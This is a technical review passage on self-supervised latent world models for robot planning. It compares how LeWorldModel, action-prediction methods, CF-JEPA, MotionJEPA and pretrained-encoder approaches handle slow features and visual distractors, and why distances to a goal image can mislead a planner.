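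Most of the tests use four simulated tasks: TwoRoom, PushT, Cube and Reacher. In TwoRoom, a dot has to find its way through two connected rooms. In PushT, a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into a given pose. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. Researchers report the success rate, which is the share of attempts that end close enough to the goal.

### LeWorldModel and slow features

LeWorldModel, which Maes and co-authors introduced in 2026, trains its encoder and dynamics model together with two losses. The first is the squared error of the predicted latent state. The second, SIGReg, prevents collapse by projecting a batch of latent states onto random directions and penalising any difference between the distribution of the projected values and a Gaussian. If an encoder gave every image the same latent state, the projected values in each direction would be identical and the penalty would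 be large.

SIGReg makes the latent states spread out, but what information spreads them depends on the prediction loss, which favours whatever is easiest to predict. Suppose that one component of the latent state must have a variance of 1 across the batch. It could record the shade of the table, which stays fixed during an episode and differs between episodes. The dynamics model could then predict it with zero error by copying the old value. If the component recorded the position of a ball instead, and the model could explain 90% of the variance in the ball's next position, the error would be 0.1. Both versions can satisfy SIGReg, so training favours recording the table's shade.

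Sobal and co-authors showed in 2022 that earlier JEPAs can be distracted by slow features, which are things that change little within an episode. Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *MotionJEPA*. When the image noise changed at every step, JEPAs did at least as well as reconstruction, but when the same noise stayed for a whole episode, they encoded the noise and neglected the moving object. Bui, Pippos and Dayoub (2026) repeated the fixed-noise test with LeWorldModel on images of a simulated robot arm in *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models*. After training, a linear probe could recover neither the gripper's position nor the cube's.

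Dreamer also stores fixed backgrounds, but its image loss still trains it to draw the walker. LeWorldModel has no image loss, so it can fail to encode the moving object at all. Karmann and colleagues found that this failure is not visible in the training loss.

They measured what the latent state keeps in simple games. In their version of Pong, the agent controls both bats, the ball moves quickly and the score changes slowly. The table shows the share of the variation in each that a large probe could not explain from the latent state. A value of 0 means the latent state records it perfectly, and 1 means the probe found nothing.

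| | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| LeWorldModel | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SMWM | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An encoder with random weights kept most of the information about the ball in Pong, and training LeWorldModel removed it. The latent state has 192 numbers and the game's state, excluding velocities, has six, so lack of space can't explain the loss. Pong is also deterministic, so a perfect dynamics model could have predicted the ball, but the ball is harder to learn than the score. Tuning LeWorldModel's settings for Pong recovered most of the information about the ball (0.16), but tuning hardly helped in Golf, which has more moving obstacles.

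The Golf results also suggest how a slow feature can fill such a large latent state. When Karmann and colleagues varied one feature at a time, LeWorldModel's latent state was nearly the same for every position of an obstacle, but small changes in the wooden background moved it along a long, curved path. A complicated enough encoding of the background can satisfy SIGReg without containing any information about the obstacles.

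An encoder can fail to represent a moving object even without a prominent distractor. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) built a pushing task with several small objects. Random actions changed 0.37% of the image per step, compared with 0.64% in PushT. LeWorldModel succeeded in 98% of attempts at PushT but in only 3 of 1,200 at the new task. Doubling the objects' radius made no difference. Making more of the image respond to actions raised the success rate from 0.5% to 53%, which suggests that the encoder had ignored changes too small to affect the prediction loss much.

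### Predicting actions instead

Sensorimotor World Models (SMWM; Ivashkov et al.) replaces SIGReg with one-step action prediction. If the encoder collapsed, the action predictor would receive the same input every time and could do no better than predict the average action. Its error would then equal the variance of the actions, so a lower error shows that the encoder hasn't collapsed completely.

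In Pong, SMWM encoded the bats almost perfectly but lost both the ball and the score. A player can ignore the score but needs to track the ball. As with AC-State, the loss favors information about what the agent controls, which is only part of what the task requires.

Another test by Ivashkov and colleagues used a triangle that could move and rotate. When the actions controlled both its position and its rotation, a decoder trained afterwards could draw the triangle sharply. When it rotated at random instead, the decoder drew a round blob, because the latent state no longer recorded the angle.

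On the small-object task, Strohm and colleagues kept SIGReg and added action prediction, which raised the success rate from 0.3% to 35%. Shuffling the recorded actions removed the improvement, so the improvement came from the link between actions and images, not the extra network. The action-prediction loss also made the objects' positions recoverable, although most actions don't move them. Strohm and colleagues report this as an empirical finding that their theory doesn't predict.

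### CF-JEPA's two parts

CF-JEPA keeps both SIGReg and action prediction but splits the latent state into a controllable part, z^c, with 128 numbers and an uncontrollable part, z^u, with 64. Each has its own dynamics model, and only the one for z^c receives the action. The total loss is

L = L_fwd + α L_inv + β L_adv + γ L_SIGReg

- L_fwd is the error in predicting the next values of both parts.
- L_inv is the error in predicting the action from two successive values of z^c.
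- L_adv is an adversarial loss like TIA's, but it removes information about the action from z^u instead of information about reward.
- L_SIGReg is LeWorldModel's regulariser.

The planner measures distance in z^c alone, so CF-JEPA aims for a partition.

The losses allow the model to store the distractor outside z^c, but don't force it to. An object that moves predictably adds little to L_fwd whichever part of the latent state stores it, and a copy in z^c doesn't make the action harder to predict. SIGReg may even encourage such a copy, because it favours variation in all 128 numbers of z^c, while two joint angles are enough to describe the pose of Reacher's arm.

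### Tests with moving rectangles

*CF-JEPA* adds coloured rectangles that slide along the edges of the image at constant speed and never cover the task. All the models trained and planned with the rectangles present. The table gives success rates with no rectangles and with two:

| | LeWorldModel | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, none | 86% | 66% | 61% |
| Reacher, two | 7% | 10% | 48% |
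| PushT, none | 96% | 83% | 78% |
| PushT, two | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| Cube, none | 74% | 84% | 81% |
| Cube, two | 42% | 84% | 85% |
| TwoRoom, none | 87% | 99% | 95% |
| TwoRoom, two | 33% | 98% | 95% |

Two rectangles at the edge of the image were enough to ruin LeWorldModel's performance on Reacher and PushT. SMWM does as well as CF-JEPA on every task except Reacher, so action prediction accounts for most of the recovery. The paper suggests that Reacher is harder because its thin arm covers little of the image.

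The split helps more as the number of rectangles grows. With 64 rectangles on PushT, SMWM's success rate fell to 27% and CF-JEPA's to 57%. With 32 on TwoRoom, the rates were 46% and 82%. SMWM's rates are averages over training runs that varied widely. Some runs collapsed completely, while others only got worse. CF-JEPA didn't collapse in any configuration.

The Cube results are less informative than they look because the actions specify where the gripper should go, so the planner must interpret the goal image but hardly needs the current one. Covering the whole scene did not change the success rate. The researchers therefore added a joint-controlled robot task with 16 rectangles as distractors. CF-JEPA brought the cube to within 3 cm of its goal in 53% of attempts, compared with 38% for SMWM and 36% for LeWorldModel. With a 6 cm threshold, CF-JEPA led SMWM by only four percentage points.

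How much performance CF-JEPA loses on clean images is hard to judge. On Reacher it scored 25 points below LeWorldModel, but the clean scores for LeWorldModel and SMWM come from those systems' own papers. When Ivashkov and colleagues ran SMWM and a SIGReg model themselves, the two did about equally well on Reacher, so some of the gap may come from differences in the experiments.

On PushT, CF-JEPA did better with rectangles (87%) than without (78%). According to the paper, SIGReg forces z^u to encode something, and on a plain white background only task information is available, whereas the rectangles give z^u something else to encode. In support of this, a probe recovered the block's position and angle from z^c more accurately after training with rectangles, and the model trained that way also scored 87% on clean images.

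Both action-prediction methods also needed tuning for each task. SMWM's weight ranged from 0.1 on TwoRoom to 30 on PushT, and CF-JEPA's α was 3 or 10.

On Reacher, the researchers used the participation ratio to measure how far each latent state had collapsed. The ratio is (Σ v_i)² / Σ v_i², where v_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction, and it equals k when the variance is spread equally over k directions. Adding two rectangles reduced the ratio from 48 to 2.2 for LeWorldModel, from 3.7 to 1.0 for SMWM and from 42 to 13 for CF-JEPA. SIGReg is meant to keep LeWorldModel's latent state spread out, but it did not prevent this collapse.

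A decoder trained afterwards could reconstruct the arm from z^c but produced only a blur from z^u, which is good evidence that z^c encodes the arm. The test images had no rectangles, so they can't show whether z^c also encodes the rectangles, and the paper reports no probe for the rectangles.

### Predicting what changed

Action prediction fails to capture the ball in Pong because the agent rarely affects the ball's motion. MotionJEPA uses a broader signal, the difference between two successive images. One network encodes this difference, o_{t+1} − o_t, as a vector d_t, and another predicts d_t from the latent states z_t and z_{t+1}. SIGReg applies to both d and z to prevent either from collapsing. A fixed background cancels in the subtraction, so d_t describes only what moved, and the latent states must encode what moved to make d_t predictable. This loss needs no recorded actions.

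MotionJEPA kept the ball, the bats and the score. It also kept the wooden background in Golf, with an error of 0.03, whereas SMWM lost it completely. MotionJEPA therefore stops a distractor from displacing other information without removing the distractor.

Karmann and colleagues also put a wood texture behind the four standard tasks, with a different section of it in each episode. The table gives success rates when the goal was 25 steps away:

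| | Reacher | PushT | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 5% | 4% | 20% |
| Action prediction | 49% | 84% | 77% |
| MotionJEPA | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| MotionJEPA with action prediction | 82% | 82% | 86% |

MotionJEPA used the same weights on every task. But the only distractor in its planning tests is a fixed background, which subtraction cancels. A moving distractor, such as traffic behind the walker, appears in the difference image along with everything else that moves, so the loss would reward storing it.

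### Do large pretrained encoders solve the problem?

DINO-WM (Zhou et al., 2024) trains only a dynamics model, using features from DINOv2, a frozen encoder pretrained on a large collection of images. Because the encoder doesn't change during this training, it can't collapse. Pretraining on so many scenes might also help the encoder handle clutter.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025, *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*) tested this with a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. They trained DINO-WM on 500 recorded sequences and then placed unfamiliar objects in the scene, such as a cooker, a teapot and a cardboard box. In the model's predictions, the new objects warped or vanished over a few steps. In one case the model also erased the green pepper the robot was supposed to pick up, and in another it predicted that a failing grasp would succeed.

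Their remedy, ReOI, changes the camera image instead of the model. It uses a vision-language model to find objects that deteriorate in the predictions and an image editor to paint them out of the camera image. DINO-WM then predicts again, and ReOI pastes the objects back into the predicted images. The similarity score for the familiar parts of the scene rose from 0.63 to 0.79, where 1 means identical, so the unfamiliar objects had been degrading the predictions of everything else too. Chen and colleagues report up to three times as many successful attempts with new objects in the scene.

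Pasting the objects back matters because a new object may be in the way. A cooker between the chopping board and the pan has no part in the recipe, but the robot can't ignore it. Chen and colleagues run a second check on the finished predictions and reject any plan in which the arm passes through such an object.

*JEPA-Bisim* also starts from frozen DINOv2 features, whose main direction of variation mostly reflects the background and layout of the scene. It trains a small encoder on top that reduces each of 196 image patches from 384 numbers to 32. With w and w′ for the reduced states of two recorded images, a and a′ for the actions taken in them, and T for the dynamics model, the bisimulation loss is

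( ‖w − w′‖ − γ ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖ )²

Unlike the usual bisimulation metric, this one lacks the reward term that normally keeps the tipping walker apart from the fallen one. The paper argues that similar dynamics are enough to identify equivalent states, but if distances satisfied the rule exactly, every state would count as equivalent to every other. The largest distance between any two states, D, would be at most γD, so it would have to be zero.

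Another loss therefore has to prevent collapse by requiring the reduced states to vary, but mainly in directions other than the dominant one. This loss and its assumption that the dominant direction represents the background may largely determine what information is kept. According to the paper, the bisimulation encoder alone would only partly reduce the influence of irrelevant features.

In a maze navigation task, DINO-WM reached the goal in 80% of attempts with the original background and 48% with the most disruptive new one. JEPA-Bisim reached it in 78% of attempts with both backgrounds. On PushT, with only 1,000 training samples, DINO-WM fell from 48% to an average of about 25% over five visual changes, while JEPA-Bisim fell from 36% to about 33%. Each figure comes from 50 attempts. Because the models were trained on unchanged scenes, these tests measure only how they handle unfamiliar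 images. A version of JEPA-Bisim that learned its image encoder from scratch was much less robust, so the pretrained features contributed to its robustness.

A frozen encoder may also lack detail that the task needs. On the small-object task, LeWorldModel's design with frozen DINOv2 features succeeded in 5% of attempts. Adding an action-prediction loss to the layers above the encoder raised this to 16%, but training a small encoder from scratch with the same loss gave 37%.

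### Distractors that look like the target

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, made the distractors resemble the thing that matters. They cut moving objects out of other recordings, recoloured them and pasted them into the scene, from none at the lowest of nine levels to eight at the highest. In TwoRoom the image then shows several moving dots and in PushT several T-shaped blocks. For Cube, they tiled whole scenes with different-coloured arms into one image. The models trained and planned at the same level:

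| Success with 0, 1 and 8 distractors | TwoRoom | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 100%, 64%, 41% | 81%, 4%, 6% | 81%, 46%, 53% |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 98%, 93%, 53% | 59%, 11%, 4% | 81%, 53%, 53% |
| ConfigWM | 97%, 97%, 94% | 49%, 47%, 36% | 83%, 74%, 68% |
| Random actions | 30% | 4% | 53% |

On PushT, adding one block reduced LeWorldModel's performance to the level of random actions and the frozen encoder's to near that level. Both had trained on images that included the extra block, so unfamiliar images can't explain the poor performance. In TwoRoom, pretraining helped as long as there were only a few extra dots.

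Shen and colleagues' ConfigWM receives a short text naming an object, such as "red T block". They trained its encoder on 57 million image pairs to use a cluttered scene and a text to predict the DINOv2 features of the same scene with only the named object left in. ConfigWM performed somewhat worse on clean PushT, but its performance fell much less as distractors were added. When the text named a different object, ConfigWM's average success rate over all levels with distractors fell from 68% to 32%, close to the 29% of random actions.

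The comparison gives ConfigWM information that the other models do not receive. It also leaves out SMWM, CF-JEPA and every other method based mainly on action prediction. Those methods have a way to find the right dot, because only one dot follows the recorded actions. AC-State found the right agent among nine mazes. PushT would be harder for them because the actions move the disc, and the disc moves the block only when they touch.

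### What a goal picture leaves open

A reward can depend on only one object in the scene, whereas the squared distance to a goal image adds up differences in everything the latent state stores. Irrelevant differences therefore become a problem again at planning time, even for a model that has learned the scene well.

An uncontrollable distractor would do no harm if the model predicted it perfectly, because it would add the same amount to the cost of every plan. Suppose the goal picture shows a different background, which adds 100 to each cost. If plan A ends with a squared task error of 1 and plan B with 4, their costs are 101 and 104, and the planner still chooses A. Similarly, adding a reward that depends only on the weather doesn't affect whether to open the curtain.

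Planning can fail when the predicted background depends slightly on the plan. If the model predicts a background distance of 10 for plan A but 9.8 for plan B, the cost of B becomes 4 + 96.04 = 100.04, and the planner chooses the worse plan because of a 2% error in the irrelevant background distance.

An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, derive a general limit on this effect. If a visual change moves the predicted end state from x to x̃, a distance r, the cost changes by at most

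r ( ‖x − g‖ + ‖x̃ − g‖ )

For plan B, r is 0.2 and the limit is about 4.0, more than A's lead of 3. Without the background mismatch, the same shift could change B's cost by at most 0.84 and A's by 0.44, which is too little to reverse their order. So storing a background that differs from the one in the goal picture makes the planner more sensitive to prediction errors.

Distractors that the agent controls are worse than those it doesn't, because their contribution to the cost differs between plans. Bui and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to put a cube in a drawer, where the goal image also shows the arm in some final pose. A plan that copies this pose without touching the cube can end closer to the goal in latent distance than a plan that grasps the cube. CF-JEPA's z^c wouldn't help, because it is designed to keep the arm.

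Their remedy is to measure distance only in slow features, the 42 directions of the latent space that change least from one frame to the next, which they identify after training. In recordings where only the robot moves things, the arm changes constantly and the objects rarely do. In a version of the model that receives 3D points instead of images, the cube's position remained easy to recover from the slow directions, while the gripper's became much harder to recover. Planning success rose from 15.8% to 21.6%, averaged over five robot tasks and two world models. Choosing among eight action sequences proposed by a trained policy improved success by 7.2 points when distance was measured in the slow directions and by 1.3 points when it was measured in the full latent space. Each model was trained only once.

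Slow features carry the task-relevant information here, although they were the distractor in the fixed-noise experiment. Slowness indicates relevance only in scenes like these, where nothing but the robot moves. When Bui and colleagues added fixed noise to the 3D model's training data, most of the slow directions came to encode the noise. With DINO-WM, whose features weren't learned from recordings of the robot, choosing by slow distance reduced success by 8.5 points.

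Describing the goal in words could avoid showing an arbitrary arm pose. Strohm and colleagues trained a small network to turn a sentence such as "push the purple object to the blue zone" into a goal for the planner. It succeeded in 84% of attempts on the navigation part of their task, compared with 100% for a goal picture, and it followed the named zone when they swapped that zone with another. But the network outputs a complete latent state, so the planner still compares every stored feature, including those the sentence doesn't mention.
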